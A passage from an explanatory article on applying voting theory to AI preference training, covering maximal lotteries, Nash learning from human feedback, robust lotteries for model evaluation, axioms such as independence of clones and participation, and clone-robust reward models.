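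Germain Kreweras published the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently developed it in more detail in 1984. Kreweras used only the direction of each majority, which would give A, B and C a third each. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered the rule or close variants of it, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015). Machine-learning researchers call it the von Neumann winner. Halpern and colleagues trace that name to work on dueling bandits, problems where an algorithm repeatedly chooses two options to compare and learns only which one won.

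### Two kinds of consistency

The simplest alternative to maximal lotteries is random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and takes that voter's first choice. On the three-response table, it would choose A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. The main argument for maximal lotteries over such alternatives is that they are the only probabilistic rule that meets both population-consistency and composition-consistency, as Brandl and Brandt prove.

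Population-consistency requires that if a rule chooses the same lottery for two separate groups of voters, such as annotators in two countries, it also chooses that lottery when their votes are pooled.

Composition-consistency concerns clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to one another, such as two wordings of the same answer. Suppose B comes in two wordings, B1 and B2. The condition has two parts:

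- The probabilities of A, C and D must stay the same, however many wordings of B there are. On its own, this part is called cloning-consistency.
- The wordings must share B's 28 percent in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options. A maximal lottery gives all of it to B1 if 55 percent of voters prefer B1 to B2.

Random dictatorship passes population-consistency and the first part of composition-consistency but fails the second part. If 55 percent of all voters prefer B1, random dictatorship chooses B1 55 percent of the time in a contest between the two wordings. In the full contest, only voters who put one of the wordings first affect how B's share is divided, so if 90 percent of those voters prefer B1, it gets 90 percent of that share.

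Brandl and Brandt also prove that a rule that names winners without assigning probabilities cannot be both population-consistent and cloning-consistent if one extra voter can always break its ties. Borda's rule is population-consistent but vulnerable to clones, while ranked pairs and Split Cycle resist clones but are not population-consistent. Brandl and colleagues present maximal lotteries as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, because they satisfy both population-consistency, the property that defines Borda's rule, and Condorcet consistency.

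The theorem also relies on background conditions, most of which are hard to object to. For example, doubling the electorate must not change the result, and a single voter who prefers X to Y must not get Y for certain. A more restrictive condition is that the supply of possible options must be infinite. Brandl and Brandt found that with a finite supply, other rules can pass both tests, although any lottery such a rule chooses is still approximately maximal.

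The original theorem of Brandl and colleagues applied to electorates described only by the fraction of voters holding each ranking. The 2026 version covers a finite number of individual voters, the usual setting in social choice theory.

### Training a language model towards the lottery

A language model already assigns a probability to every response, so developers can train it to behave like a lottery. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed a method for doing this, usually called NLHF, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The method first replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. A preference model can represent a cycle, which a reward model can't do because it ranks responses by a single score.

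The second step is a game in which each player chooses a policy. A policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other policy's. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by switching alone. Halpern and colleagues note that when there is one prompt, a finite list of responses, and no other terms in the objective, the equilibrium policy is exactly the maximal lottery.

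There are too many possible responses to write out the margin table, so training approaches the equilibrium through self-play. The current policy produces one response, and an opponent built from the same model produces another. The preference model compares the two, and its prediction serves as the reward for the current policy. Simple versions of self-play can circle the equilibrium without settling, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always responds to the last round. Then only the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, and storing many copies of a large model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues use an opponent that blends the current policy with the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this training. They prove that the latest policy then converges without averaging, in an idealised setting with a separate probability for each response.

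As in RLHF, the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If π and π′ are the two policies and μ is the reference policy, the payoff to π becomes

P(π preferred to π′) − τ × KL(π, μ) + τ × KL(π′, μ).

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty guarantees exactly one equilibrium, but that equilibrium is no longer the maximal lottery. Each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(s/τ), where s is the share of people who prefer it to the equilibrium policy's output.

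Suppose X and Y are the only possible responses and 60 percent of people prefer X. The maximal lottery always chooses X. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces each response half the time, the trained policy produces X 73 percent of the time. If the reference policy produces X only 10 percent of the time, the trained policy produces X 23 percent of the time, so Y is still the usual answer even though most people prefer X. At τ = 0.01, the trained policy produces X more than 99.9 percent of the time with either reference policy. A large penalty can therefore make the rule lose its Condorcet consistency, and a policy trained this way never completely drops a response that the reference policy could produce, even one like D.

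As the penalty approaches zero, the equilibrium behaves like a maximal lottery again. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is tied, this lottery consists of a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses, because in a mix of only two, a majority would prefer one to the other, and the preferred one would beat the mix.

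### What the experiments show

Munos and colleagues tested several versions of NLHF on summarising text, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. It preferred their best version's summaries to those from an RLHF baseline 59.8 percent of the time. A version that played only against its current self won 48.9 percent of the time, about even with RLHF. They do not claim that NLHF is better, because the two approaches learned from different kinds of model, the quality of those models also affects the result, and the team did not tune the methods carefully. A win rate on summaries also doesn't show how a method handles cycles.

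Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested that more directly. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for its favourite colour and trained its answers on 2,048 comparisons between red, green and blue. For each comparison, they drew one voter from a made-up population and two of the colours, then recorded which colour the voter preferred. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with a self-play method related to NLHF.

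| Voters' rankings | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 red-green-blue, 3 blue-red-green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| 2 red-blue, 3 blue-red (no green) | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| 1 red-green-blue, 1 green-blue-red, 1 blue-red-green | Green, always | Each colour about 33% |

In the first population, blue is the Condorcet winner, but red has the highest Borda score, 7 points to blue's 6. RLHF chose red there and blue when green wasn't an option. In the even cycle, RLHF settled on one colour even though the data favoured none, while self-play produced the maximal lottery.

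These results show that the training can reproduce the theory when there are three one-word answers and every voter has a fixed ranking. The experiment doesn't test long answers, real annotators or conflicting views on how an assistant should behave. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also conclude from the first two populations that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives, which means that a third option doesn't affect the choice between two others. The experiment supports this only for cases like theirs, where blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green. The property fails in the four-response table, where A would be certain to win if A and B were the only options, but has a 33 percent chance, and B a 28 percent chance, once C and D are included.

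One theoretical result with a practical use is that people who are indifferent between two responses don't distort the outcome if they choose between them at random. Developers can encourage this by shuffling the order of the two responses, so that a habit of clicking the first one doesn't favour either.

### When the mix of voters changes

Lanctot and colleagues proposed using maximal lotteries to compare whole AI systems, which public leaderboards usually rank with a Bradley–Terry model. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* that the result can depend heavily on who happened to vote.

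In their example, three AI models serve English and Spanish speakers, and every majority is 80–20. English speakers prefer Model 1 to both others and Model 2 to Model 3. Spanish speakers form a cycle, with Model 1 over Model 2, Model 2 over Model 3, and Model 3 over Model 1. Solving the game for different mixes of voters gives these lotteries:

| English speakers among the voters | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
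|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 40% | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Model 3's probability of being selected falls from almost half to zero between the last two rows. With 51 percent English speakers, the lottery always selects Model 1, even though Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by 80 to 20.

Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries to guard against this. A robust lottery maximises the worst expected margin over a range of possible voter mixes, rather than relying on one pooled table. A number ρ sets the range. At ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary maximal lottery for the observed mix, at ρ = 0.1 up to a tenth of the weight can move between groups, and at ρ = 1 any mix is possible. In the example, the robust lottery at ρ = 1 selects Model 1 with probability two-thirds and Model 2 with probability one-third. In either language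 group, this lottery wins at least 40 percent of comparisons against any rival, whereas Model 1 alone can win as few as 20 percent. A robust lottery can still be computed with a linear program.

They tested the idea on votes from LMArena, a site where users compare the answers of two AI models, and HUMAINE, a dataset of comparisons from people of different demographic groups. They grouped LMArena users by the language of their prompts and HUMAINE participants by ethnic group, and set aside 20 percent of the votes for testing. The groups often disagreed. For each of the five most disputed pairs of models on LMArena, when two voters were drawn from different language groups, the majorities of those groups preferred different models 42 to 47 percent of the time.

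The ordinary maximal lottery for LMArena put nearly all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. As ρ increased, more weight went to other 2025 models, such as o3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The win rate rose in the worst-served group on both datasets and fell slightly in the best-served groups. On LMArena, the gap between win rates on the votes used to calculate the lottery and on held-out votes also shrank, from about 6 percent at ρ = 0 to about 2 percent at ρ = 1.

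Robust lotteries violate population-consistency when there are three or more options. They also protect only the groups that someone has defined, and prompt language was the only identifier in the LMArena data. If developers can tell which group a user belongs to, they could use a different model for each group. A shared lottery makes most sense when they can't identify a user's group, or when everyone has to get the same system.

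### Is a random answer acceptable?

Some choices call for one consistent behaviour. If an assistant refused a dangerous request two times out of three, a user who asked five times would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one answer. With the question about lending money to a brother, one person could get a firm recommendation and another in the same situation a list of questions, purely by chance. Variation in what an assistant is willing to do is harder to accept than the random variation in wording that language models usually produce.

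Political theorists raise a similar objection to elections. Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy, but they think a small group that often votes on where to meet might welcome one. They also think acceptance depends partly on how much randomness there is. A maximal lottery is less random than random dictatorship, which gives some chance to every option that any voter puts first. In simulations they cite with up to 30 options, maximal lotteries gave a positive probability to fewer than four options on average.

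They also think it matters how often the choice recurs. Someone who faces a single draw may prefer a certain but mediocre result, while over many draws the good and bad results average out. When an assistant answers the same kind of request thousands of times a day, the probabilities become shares of all its answers. Drawing by lot therefore seems to suit its developers, but a user who asks once still gets a single draw.

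Supporters of randomising reply that a fixed choice is no better founded. As Halpern and colleagues put it, any deterministic target has to break the cycle somewhere. This is hard to answer when three options form a cycle with equal majorities, because a rule that treats voters and options equally has no basis for choosing one. In the four-response table, the majorities are unequal, and choosing A overrules the smallest one in the cycle. This is a reason to choose A, though a supporter of Borda's rule need not accept it. A fixed choice in an uneven cycle is therefore better described as disputable than arbitrary.

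A second argument for maximal lotteries concerns welfare. Halpern and colleagues report that, if annotators' answers follow a Bradley–Terry model, no rule that uses only anonymous comparisons guarantees voters clearly higher average welfare in the worst case than maximal lotteries do.

But the lottery doesn't remove the instability of a cycle. No option beats the lottery before the draw, but a majority would still prefer another response to whichever one is drawn. Developers who need one behaviour could draw once and keep the result, which would at least give A, B and C a fair chance. They could instead draw once for each user, so that users gain nothing by asking again, though two people with the same question could still get different answers.

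## Which good properties can one rule combine?

Theorists judge voting rules by general properties, called axioms, as well as by individual examples. Besides Condorcet consistency and Pareto optimality, the most discussed axioms concern how adding options, changing a ballot or adding voters may affect the result. Each sounds reasonable, but no rule can satisfy certain combinations of them.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

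Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the order of X and Y in the collective ranking depend only on how each voter orders X and Y. Borda's rule violates it. In an example from Eric Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), 45 percent of voters rank X-Z-Y and 55 percent rank Y-X-Z. With 3, 2 and 1 points per ballot, X beats Y by 245 to 210. If the 45 percent move Z to last place, Y beats X by 255 to 245, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

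IIA is attractive because it prevents spoilers. Maskin imagines a Republican primary in which 40 percent rank Trump-Kasich-Rubio, 25 percent Rubio-Kasich-Trump and 35 percent Kasich-Trump-Rubio. Trump wins under plurality because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich, whom 60 percent prefer to Trump.

Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that a rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy both IIA and Pareto optimality only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's preferences always decide the order. The result applies to rules that must produce a collective ranking from every possible set of ballots. The proof starts by calling a group of voters decisive for A over B if A finishes above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A.

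1. A group that is decisive for one pair decides every pair. Suppose its members rank A-B-C, while everyone else puts B first and orders A and C as they like. The group puts A above B, and Pareto optimality puts B above C, so A is above C. By IIA, A finishes above C whenever the whole group prefers A to C, whatever the others think. Repeating this step with other options covers every pair.
2. Any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Split it in two. Let one part rank A-B-C, the other part B-C-A, and everyone outside the group C-A-B. The whole group prefers B to C, so B is above C. If A is above C, the part that ranks A-B-C has prevailed alone against everyone else. If not, B is above A, and the part that ranks B-C-A has prevailed alone.

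Pareto optimality makes the group of all voters decisive. Splitting this group repeatedly leaves a single voter who decides everything. Step 2 uses the rankings that produce Condorcet's paradox, so the theorem extends the problem of majority cycles to every rule that compares options pair by pair.

### What could replace IIA?

Like Borda's other defenders, Maskin treats a wider gap between two options in a voter's ranking as a sign of a stronger preference, and he thinks IIA is too strict because it excludes this evidence. He proves that wider gaps do indicate stronger preferences on average if an observer has no advance reason to treat any option differently. His modified condition lets the collective order of X and Y depend on how each voter orders them and on how many options the voter places between them.

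He then proves that only Borda's rule satisfies this condition, treats voters and options equally, and meets some mild requirements. One of these requirements is positive responsiveness. If X rises relative to Y in someone's ranking, X must not fall relative to Y in the result, and a tie between them must break in X's favour.

A simple example shows why the modified condition leads to Borda's points. Suppose a third of the voters hold each of the rankings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Equal treatment requires a three-way tie. Two-thirds of the voters put X one place above Y, and one-third put Y two places above X. Under the modified condition, only these gaps affect the order of X and Y, so a two-place gap must count twice as much as a one-place gap, as it does under Borda.

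Maskin's claim that the modified condition still prevents spoilers depends on how he defines them. He treats an absent option as one that everybody ranks last, and a spoiler as one that changes the result when some voters move it to first place. In the loan example, C changes the result without any voter ranking it first. If everyone ranks C last, Borda chooses A by 160 points to 140. If B's 40 supporters then move C up to second, as in the original example, Borda chooses B.

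Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend it to finite electorates by requiring that a small change in preferences doesn't affect the result too much. For three options, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy the modified condition and other sensible criteria but are far from Borda. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that when there are more than three options and voters are treated alike, adding Pareto optimality leaves only Borda's rule.

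*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens IIA in a different way, called Coherent IIA. Roughly, other options may cancel X's defeat of Y only by creating or strengthening majority cycles. Together with five widely satisfied axioms, this condition singles out Split Cycle. The choice between Borda and Split Cycle therefore depends partly on whether other options should affect the comparison of X and Y through how far apart voters place the two, as in Borda, or through conflicts among majorities, as in Split Cycle.

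### Monotonicity

Monotonicity requires that a winning option still wins after some voters move it up their rankings and change nothing else. Instant-runoff voting violates this requirement. In the earlier example with a Democrat D, a moderate Republican M and a more extreme Republican R, 37 percent of voters rank D-M-R, and R wins. Suppose 13 percent of all voters, drawn from that group, move R from last place to first. D now has 27 percent of first places and M has 28, so D drops out instead of M. M then beats R by 52–48, so R loses because these voters ranked it higher.

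Rules based on margins usually avoid this, because moving X up can only widen X's victories and narrow its defeats. Maskin's result implies that Borda's rule is monotonic, and Schulze proves that his own rule is monotonic and states that minimax is too. Under Copeland's rule, X's score can't fall and no rival's can rise. Under Kemeny's rule, a ranking with X on top gains agreement with every pairwise judgment that moved in X's favour, and no other ranking gains more. Under ranked pairs and Split Cycle, X can win despite a pairwise defeat because of a chain of majorities starting at X, and moving X up can't weaken that chain.

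Maximal lotteries violate monotonicity if monotonicity means that an option's probability must not fall when the option gains support. In the four-response table, C's probability fell from 38 to 36 percent after some voters moved C above A.

### Participation

Participation requires that nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying away. If X wins and one more voter joins, the new winner must not be an option that this voter ranks below X. Borda's rule satisfies participation because a voter who prefers X to Y always gives more points to X than to Y.

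Minimax fails. Suppose three voters rank A-D-C-B, three A-D-B-C, five D-B-C-A and four B-C-A-D. Then four more arrive who rank C-A-B-D.

| Option | Worst defeat with 15 voters | Worst defeat with 19 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 votes, to B and C | 7 votes, to C |
| B | 7 votes, to D | 3 votes, to D |
| C | 9 votes, to B | 5 votes, to B |
| D | 5 votes, to A | 9 votes, to A |

Minimax chooses A without the newcomers and B with them, and all four newcomers prefer A to B.

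Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner has this problem when there are at least four options and enough voters. The same ballots are enough to prove it. A Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation can't choose an option that loses to a rival by more than the rival's worst defeat. Among the 15 voters, D loses to A by 5 votes and A's worst defeat is by 3, so D can't win. If D did win and four more voters joined, ranking D first and A second, participation would require D to keep winning. But A would now beat every other option by one vote, so Condorcet consistency would require A to win.

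This argument also rules out B and C, because each loses to D by 7 and D's worst defeat is 5. A must therefore win with 15 voters. After the four C-A-B-D voters join, participation requires the winner to be C or A. But A now loses to C by 7, while C's worst defeat is 5, and C loses to B by 5, while B's worst defeat is 3. The same argument therefore rules out both A and C, leaving no possible winner. With three options, minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order has both properties.

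Recruited annotators are unlikely to stay away strategically, so the failure matters mainly because extra data can make the result worse for the people who supplied it.

Moulin's theorem does not apply to lotteries. When a voter joins, the old maximal lottery at least ties the new one among the original voters, and the new one at least ties the old one once the newcomer is included. So if one option is drawn from each lottery, the newcomer is at least as likely to prefer the option from the new lottery as the option from the old one.

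### Reinforcement

A rule satisfies reinforcement if, whenever two separate groups have some winning options in common, it chooses exactly those options when the groups pool their votes. Borda's rule satisfies reinforcement because the points from the two groups add up. Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency, which is slightly weaker because the rule must still choose the shared winners but may choose other options too.

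Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule for choosing winners combines reinforcement with Condorcet consistency. The loan example with Saari's extra voters shows why. A is the Condorcet winner among the first 100 people. The other 90 form an even cycle, so a rule that treats options equally declares a three-way tie. A wins in both groups, so reinforcement requires A to win overall, but B is the Condorcet winner among all 190 voters. Treating options unequally doesn't help, because whichever option the rule chooses in the cycle can take A's place in a relabelled version of the example. Population-consistency, a weaker condition than reinforcement, conflicts with Condorcet consistency in the same way. According to Brandl and Brandt, the conflict already arises with three options and at most nine voters.

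Kemeny's rule avoids the conflict if it outputs a whole ranking. A ranking that matches the most judgments in each of two groups also matches the most in the combined group. In the example, the first group's best ranking is A-B-C, while the second group's three best rankings are A-C-B, C-B-A and B-A-C. A comes first in a best ranking for each group, but the groups share no best ranking, so reinforcement for rankings doesn't apply.

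### Clones

Independence of clones requires that adding or removing a clone doesn't affect whether any non-clone wins, or whether the winner is one of the clones. In the loan example, every voter ranks B and C next to each other, so C is a clone of B. Without C, A wins 60–40. With C, Borda's rule chooses B, even though every voter ranks C below B.

Adding more clones can overturn a larger majority. Suppose 90 of 100 voters prefer A to B, and someone adds nine rewrites of B that every voter ranks directly below it. A gets 900 points from the 90 voters and none from the other ten. B gets 810 points from the 90 and 100 from the other ten, so B wins 910 to 900.

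The copies can be as good as the original. For example, the four-response table could include a second wording of A that does exactly as well as A against every other response and ties with A.

| Rule | Winner before | Winner after adding a second wording of A |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | C |
| Copeland | A, B and C tie | C |
| Kemeny | A | C |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle | A | One of the two wordings of A |

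C benefits because Borda, Copeland and Kemeny now count its victory over A twice. A second wording of B would instead make A the Borda winner. Under these rules, the winner can therefore depend on how many paraphrases of each response are in the data.

Minimax fails for another reason. Suppose 55 percent of voters prefer B to A, and B comes in three wordings that beat one another in a cycle by about two to one. Each wording then loses to another by about 33 percentage points. A's worst defeat is only 10 points, so minimax chooses A.

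### The rules compared

| Rule | Condorcet consistency | Monotonicity | Participation | Population-consistency | Independence of clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
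| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For every rule except minimax and Split Cycle, the entries on Condorcet consistency, population-consistency and clones come from Lanctot and colleagues. Split Cycle's entries on Condorcet consistency and clones come from Brandl and Brandt. Minimax is Condorcet-consistent by definition, and Schulze reports that it is vulnerable to clones. Neither minimax nor Split Cycle is population-consistent, by Young and Levenglick's theorem. In the participation column, every "No" follows from Moulin's theorem. The arguments above support the two "Yes" entries in that column and all the monotonicity entries.

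Maximal lotteries satisfy participation only in terms of expected margins, so a voter who joins can still get a worse option in the random draw. Ranked pairs resists clones only with a suitable tie-breaking rule. Zavist and Tideman found that the original definition does not always resist them.

Among Condorcet-consistent rules that name a winner, ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle have better combinations of properties in the table than Copeland, minimax and Kemeny. The choice between the first three and Borda depends on whether consistent results when groups are pooled matter more than resistance to clones. For AI responses, there is a good case for prioritising clone resistance, since a developer can generate hundreds of paraphrases at almost no cost.

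### Near-copies

Real paraphrases are seldom exact clones, because a few people will rank another answer between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how close two options are by the share of voters who rank anything between them and, separately, by the average number of options ranked between them. A pair can be close by one measure and far apart by the other. For example, if nine of ten voters rank two options side by side and the tenth ranks them first and last in a list of 100, only 10 percent of voters separate the pair, but the average number of options between them is 9.8.

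Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority when there are two options can give perfect protection, however close the copies are. Suppose 500 voters rank A-B-C, 500 rank C-B-A and one ranks A-C-B. Only the last voter puts C between A and B, so A and B are near-copies. A beats both rivals by one vote, so every Condorcet-consistent rule chooses it. If you remove A, B should win instead, but C beats B by one vote.

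He then requires only that you can remove at least one of the two near-copies without changing the result. Ranked pairs and Schulze still fail this requirement when there are four or more options. In one version of his example, 13 of 1,000 voters separate the near-copies A and B. Both rules choose A when all four options are available, C if you remove B, and D if you remove A.

Under ranked pairs or Schulze, a near-copy can cause these failures only when some majorities are almost tied or almost equal in size. In the 1,000-voter example, every margin except A's over B is 12 votes or fewer. If 13 voters separate A from B, the margins of A and B over any third option can't differ by more than 26 votes.

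Delemazure also proves that with an odd number of voters and a Smith set of at most three options, ranked pairs, Schulze, Copeland and Kemeny all meet the weaker requirement. In the simplest case, there is a Condorcet winner. At most one of the near-copies can be that winner, so removing the other does not change the result.

He tested rules on Scottish local elections, figure-skating results and small groups' rankings of AI-written statements. None of the 1,070 Scottish elections had a pair of exact clones, but 22 of the 48 skating competitions did, partly because each had only seven to nine judges. The closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under rules that resist exact clones. Resistance to exact clones is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to how a rule treats paraphrases.

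Maximal lotteries have the same limitation. Halpern and colleagues note that they withstand exact clones, but that an approximate clone can change the lottery no matter how close the copy is. In the example with 1,001 voters, the lottery always selects C when only B and C are available, but adding A, a near-copy of B, makes it always select A. This jump again depends on one-vote margins. If the original options have a single maximal lottery and their margins stay fixed, the combined probability of an option and its copy approaches the option's original probability as the copy gets closer.

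### Training that tolerates paraphrases

The problem is larger for reward models. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to produce a few kinds of answer in many wordings, and that the number of wordings in the data depends as much on sampling and filtering as on human preference. With equal numbers of comparisons, standard Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in the same order as Borda's rule, so every extra wording counts as another opponent.

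Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what a more stable method would do. They represent each response as a point, with similar responses close together, and assume that each annotator's valuation changes gradually with distance. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one meets two conditions:

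- The new response and the original get scores within δ of each other.
- No existing response's score changes by more than δ.

They require this only when the data match the population's true pairwise shares, since extra comparisons might otherwise correct a poor estimate.

Bradley–Terry training with a standard penalty on large scores is provably not robust. The four-response table shows why. If an option's comparison with itself counts as 50 percent, B has the highest average share, at 52 percent, before the second wording of A is added. Adding that wording lowers B's average to 48.6 percent, and C leads with 52.2 percent. Making the two wordings more alike doesn't reduce this change, so no ε is small enough to prevent it.

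Their remedy gives each response x a weight w(x). Imagine picking a random point in the space of possible responses and finding the nearest response in the data. The weight w(x) is the probability that this nearest response is x. Training then chooses scores r that minimise

−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x preferred to y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)².

The first sum covers pairs of responses, P is the pairwise share, σ is the logistic function, and λ sets the penalty on large scores. Without the weights, this is the standard loss.

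For example, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Procaccia and colleagues add a fourth response very close to the last one. The weights of these two are now 0.395 and 0.025, for a total of 0.42. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Most of the new response's weight comes from its neighbour, so the loss barely changes. They prove that the weighted method is robust by their definition.

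The weighted method ranks responses by a weighted average of their pairwise shares. If the two wordings of A share A's original weight, B's average returns to 52 percent and B leads again. But the method is still a version of Borda's rule and can fail to select a Condorcet winner.

It also doesn't solve the loan example. B and C are clones, but everyone prefers B to C, so the annotators don't value them almost equally. With weights of one-half for A and one-quarter each for B and C, B's weighted average is 57.5 percent and A's is 55, so B still wins because of C. The method guards against repeated versions of equally good answers, but doesn't stop someone from adding inferior variants to help a favourite.

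Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Under standard training, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art overtook it after the researchers added near-copies. Under weighted training, the average scores for the three topics changed little. The researchers present this as an illustration that clones can cause trouble, not as evidence of how often they do. The proofs assume many comparisons for every pair, while each response in the experiment appeared in only one comparison. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses so that each group has more data.

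The harder problem is choosing a measure of similarity. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the embedding (the way of turning text into points), the distance measure and the space of possible responses. "Lend him the money" and "Don't lend him the money" differ by one word, and an embedding that puts them close together would treat opposite advice as near-duplicates. An unusual response can also get a large weight just because no other response in the data is near it, and every other response's score then depends heavily on how that response compares with the unusual one. Developers should check which responses the measure groups together before they trust the weights.

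### Letting the data choose the rule

Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, suggest choosing a rule by how consistent its results are. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, takes a list of acceptable rules and works as follows:

1. Split the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each rule to both groups and measure how much its two rankings disagree. Each pair of options in opposite order counts as 1, and each pair that is tied in either ranking counts as ½.
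3. Choose the rule with the lowest average disagreement over many random splits.

For example, if a rule ranks the options A-B-C-D in one half and A-C-B-D in the other, the disagreement is 1. The penalty for ties stops a rule from doing well by always returning ties. Berker and colleagues also consider only rules that treat voters and options equally, because a rule that ignored the votes and always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent.

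The idea comes partly from peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate panels, which disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers. AI developers have a similar concern, since a model's behaviour shouldn't depend on which annotators they happened to recruit.

In simulations where voters made noisy estimates of one correct ranking, the method selected the rule most likely to recover that ranking. The method doesn't assume that a correct ranking exists, so developers can also use it when annotators disagree about values.

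But a rule can make the same mistake in both halves, as Borda's rule can when both contain the same excess of paraphrases. Restricting the list to rules that resist clones would prevent this mistake for exact copies, and restricting it to Condorcet-consistent rules would make the whole procedure Condorcet-consistent. Monotonicity and participation don't carry over so easily, because changing or adding one ballot can also change which rule the procedure selects.

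## How often does no option beat all the others?

Condorcet-consistent rules can select different winners only when there is no Condorcet winner. If that rarely happens, the choice among ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries matters much less than the choice between any of them and Borda's rule. Borda's rule can select a different option even when there is a Condorcet winner, as in the three-response table.

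### Voters who rank at random

The smallest case has three voters and three options. Each voter can hold any of six rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each result needs at least two voters, so the three voters must agree with these results at least six times in total. No ranking can agree with all three results, because they are circular, so each voter must agree with exactly two. Only A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B do so, and each disagrees with a different result, so each voter must hold a different one of these rankings. The three rankings can be assigned to the voters in six ways. The opposite cycle adds another six, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 percent, produce a cycle.

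Theorists call it impartial culture when each voter independently picks a ranking and every ranking is equally likely. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a cycle among three options rises to 8.8 percent. You can find this limit from A's chance of winning. Someone who prefers A to B also prefers A to C with probability 2/3, which gives A's two margins a correlation of 1/3. With many voters the margins are close to normally distributed, and the chance that both are positive is

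1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) = 30.4 percent.

B and C have the same chance, so there is a Condorcet winner 91.2 percent of the time.

More options make a Condorcet winner less likely. In simulations of impartial culture with 25 voters, 8 percent of elections with three options had no Condorcet winner, compared with 24 percent with five and 48 percent with ten. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that, with very many voters, the chance of a winner falls with every added option and approaches zero.

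Some distributions of rankings produce cycles more often than impartial culture, which is sometimes wrongly described as the worst case. For example, if every voter picks at random from just A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, three voters form a cycle 22 percent of the time, and a large electorate almost always does. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) identifies the distribution that makes a Condorcet winner least likely for any number of options and any odd number of voters. Impartial culture is still a pessimistic assumption because it means the population is evenly split on every pair.

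### Few annotators and many responses

Liu and colleagues consider a language model that can produce a very large number of responses. They require a reward model only to give X a higher score than Y whenever a majority prefers X, whatever the size of the majority. Their first result is that, if no pair is tied, such a reward model exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. A single score per response can't represent a cycle. Without a cycle, there is a Condorcet winner, which can get the highest score. The remaining responses have their own Condorcet winner, which gets the next highest score, and so on.

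The theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist, but training may not find them. For example, the three-response table has no cycle, but a fitted Bradley–Terry model still ranks B above A.

Liu and colleagues' other results use the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. Each annotator ranks the responses by repeatedly drawing one from those remaining, with probabilities proportional to their weights. All annotators use the same weights and draw independently. Equal weights give impartial culture. Liu and colleagues also assume that the weights are bounded, meaning the largest is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest, however many responses there are.

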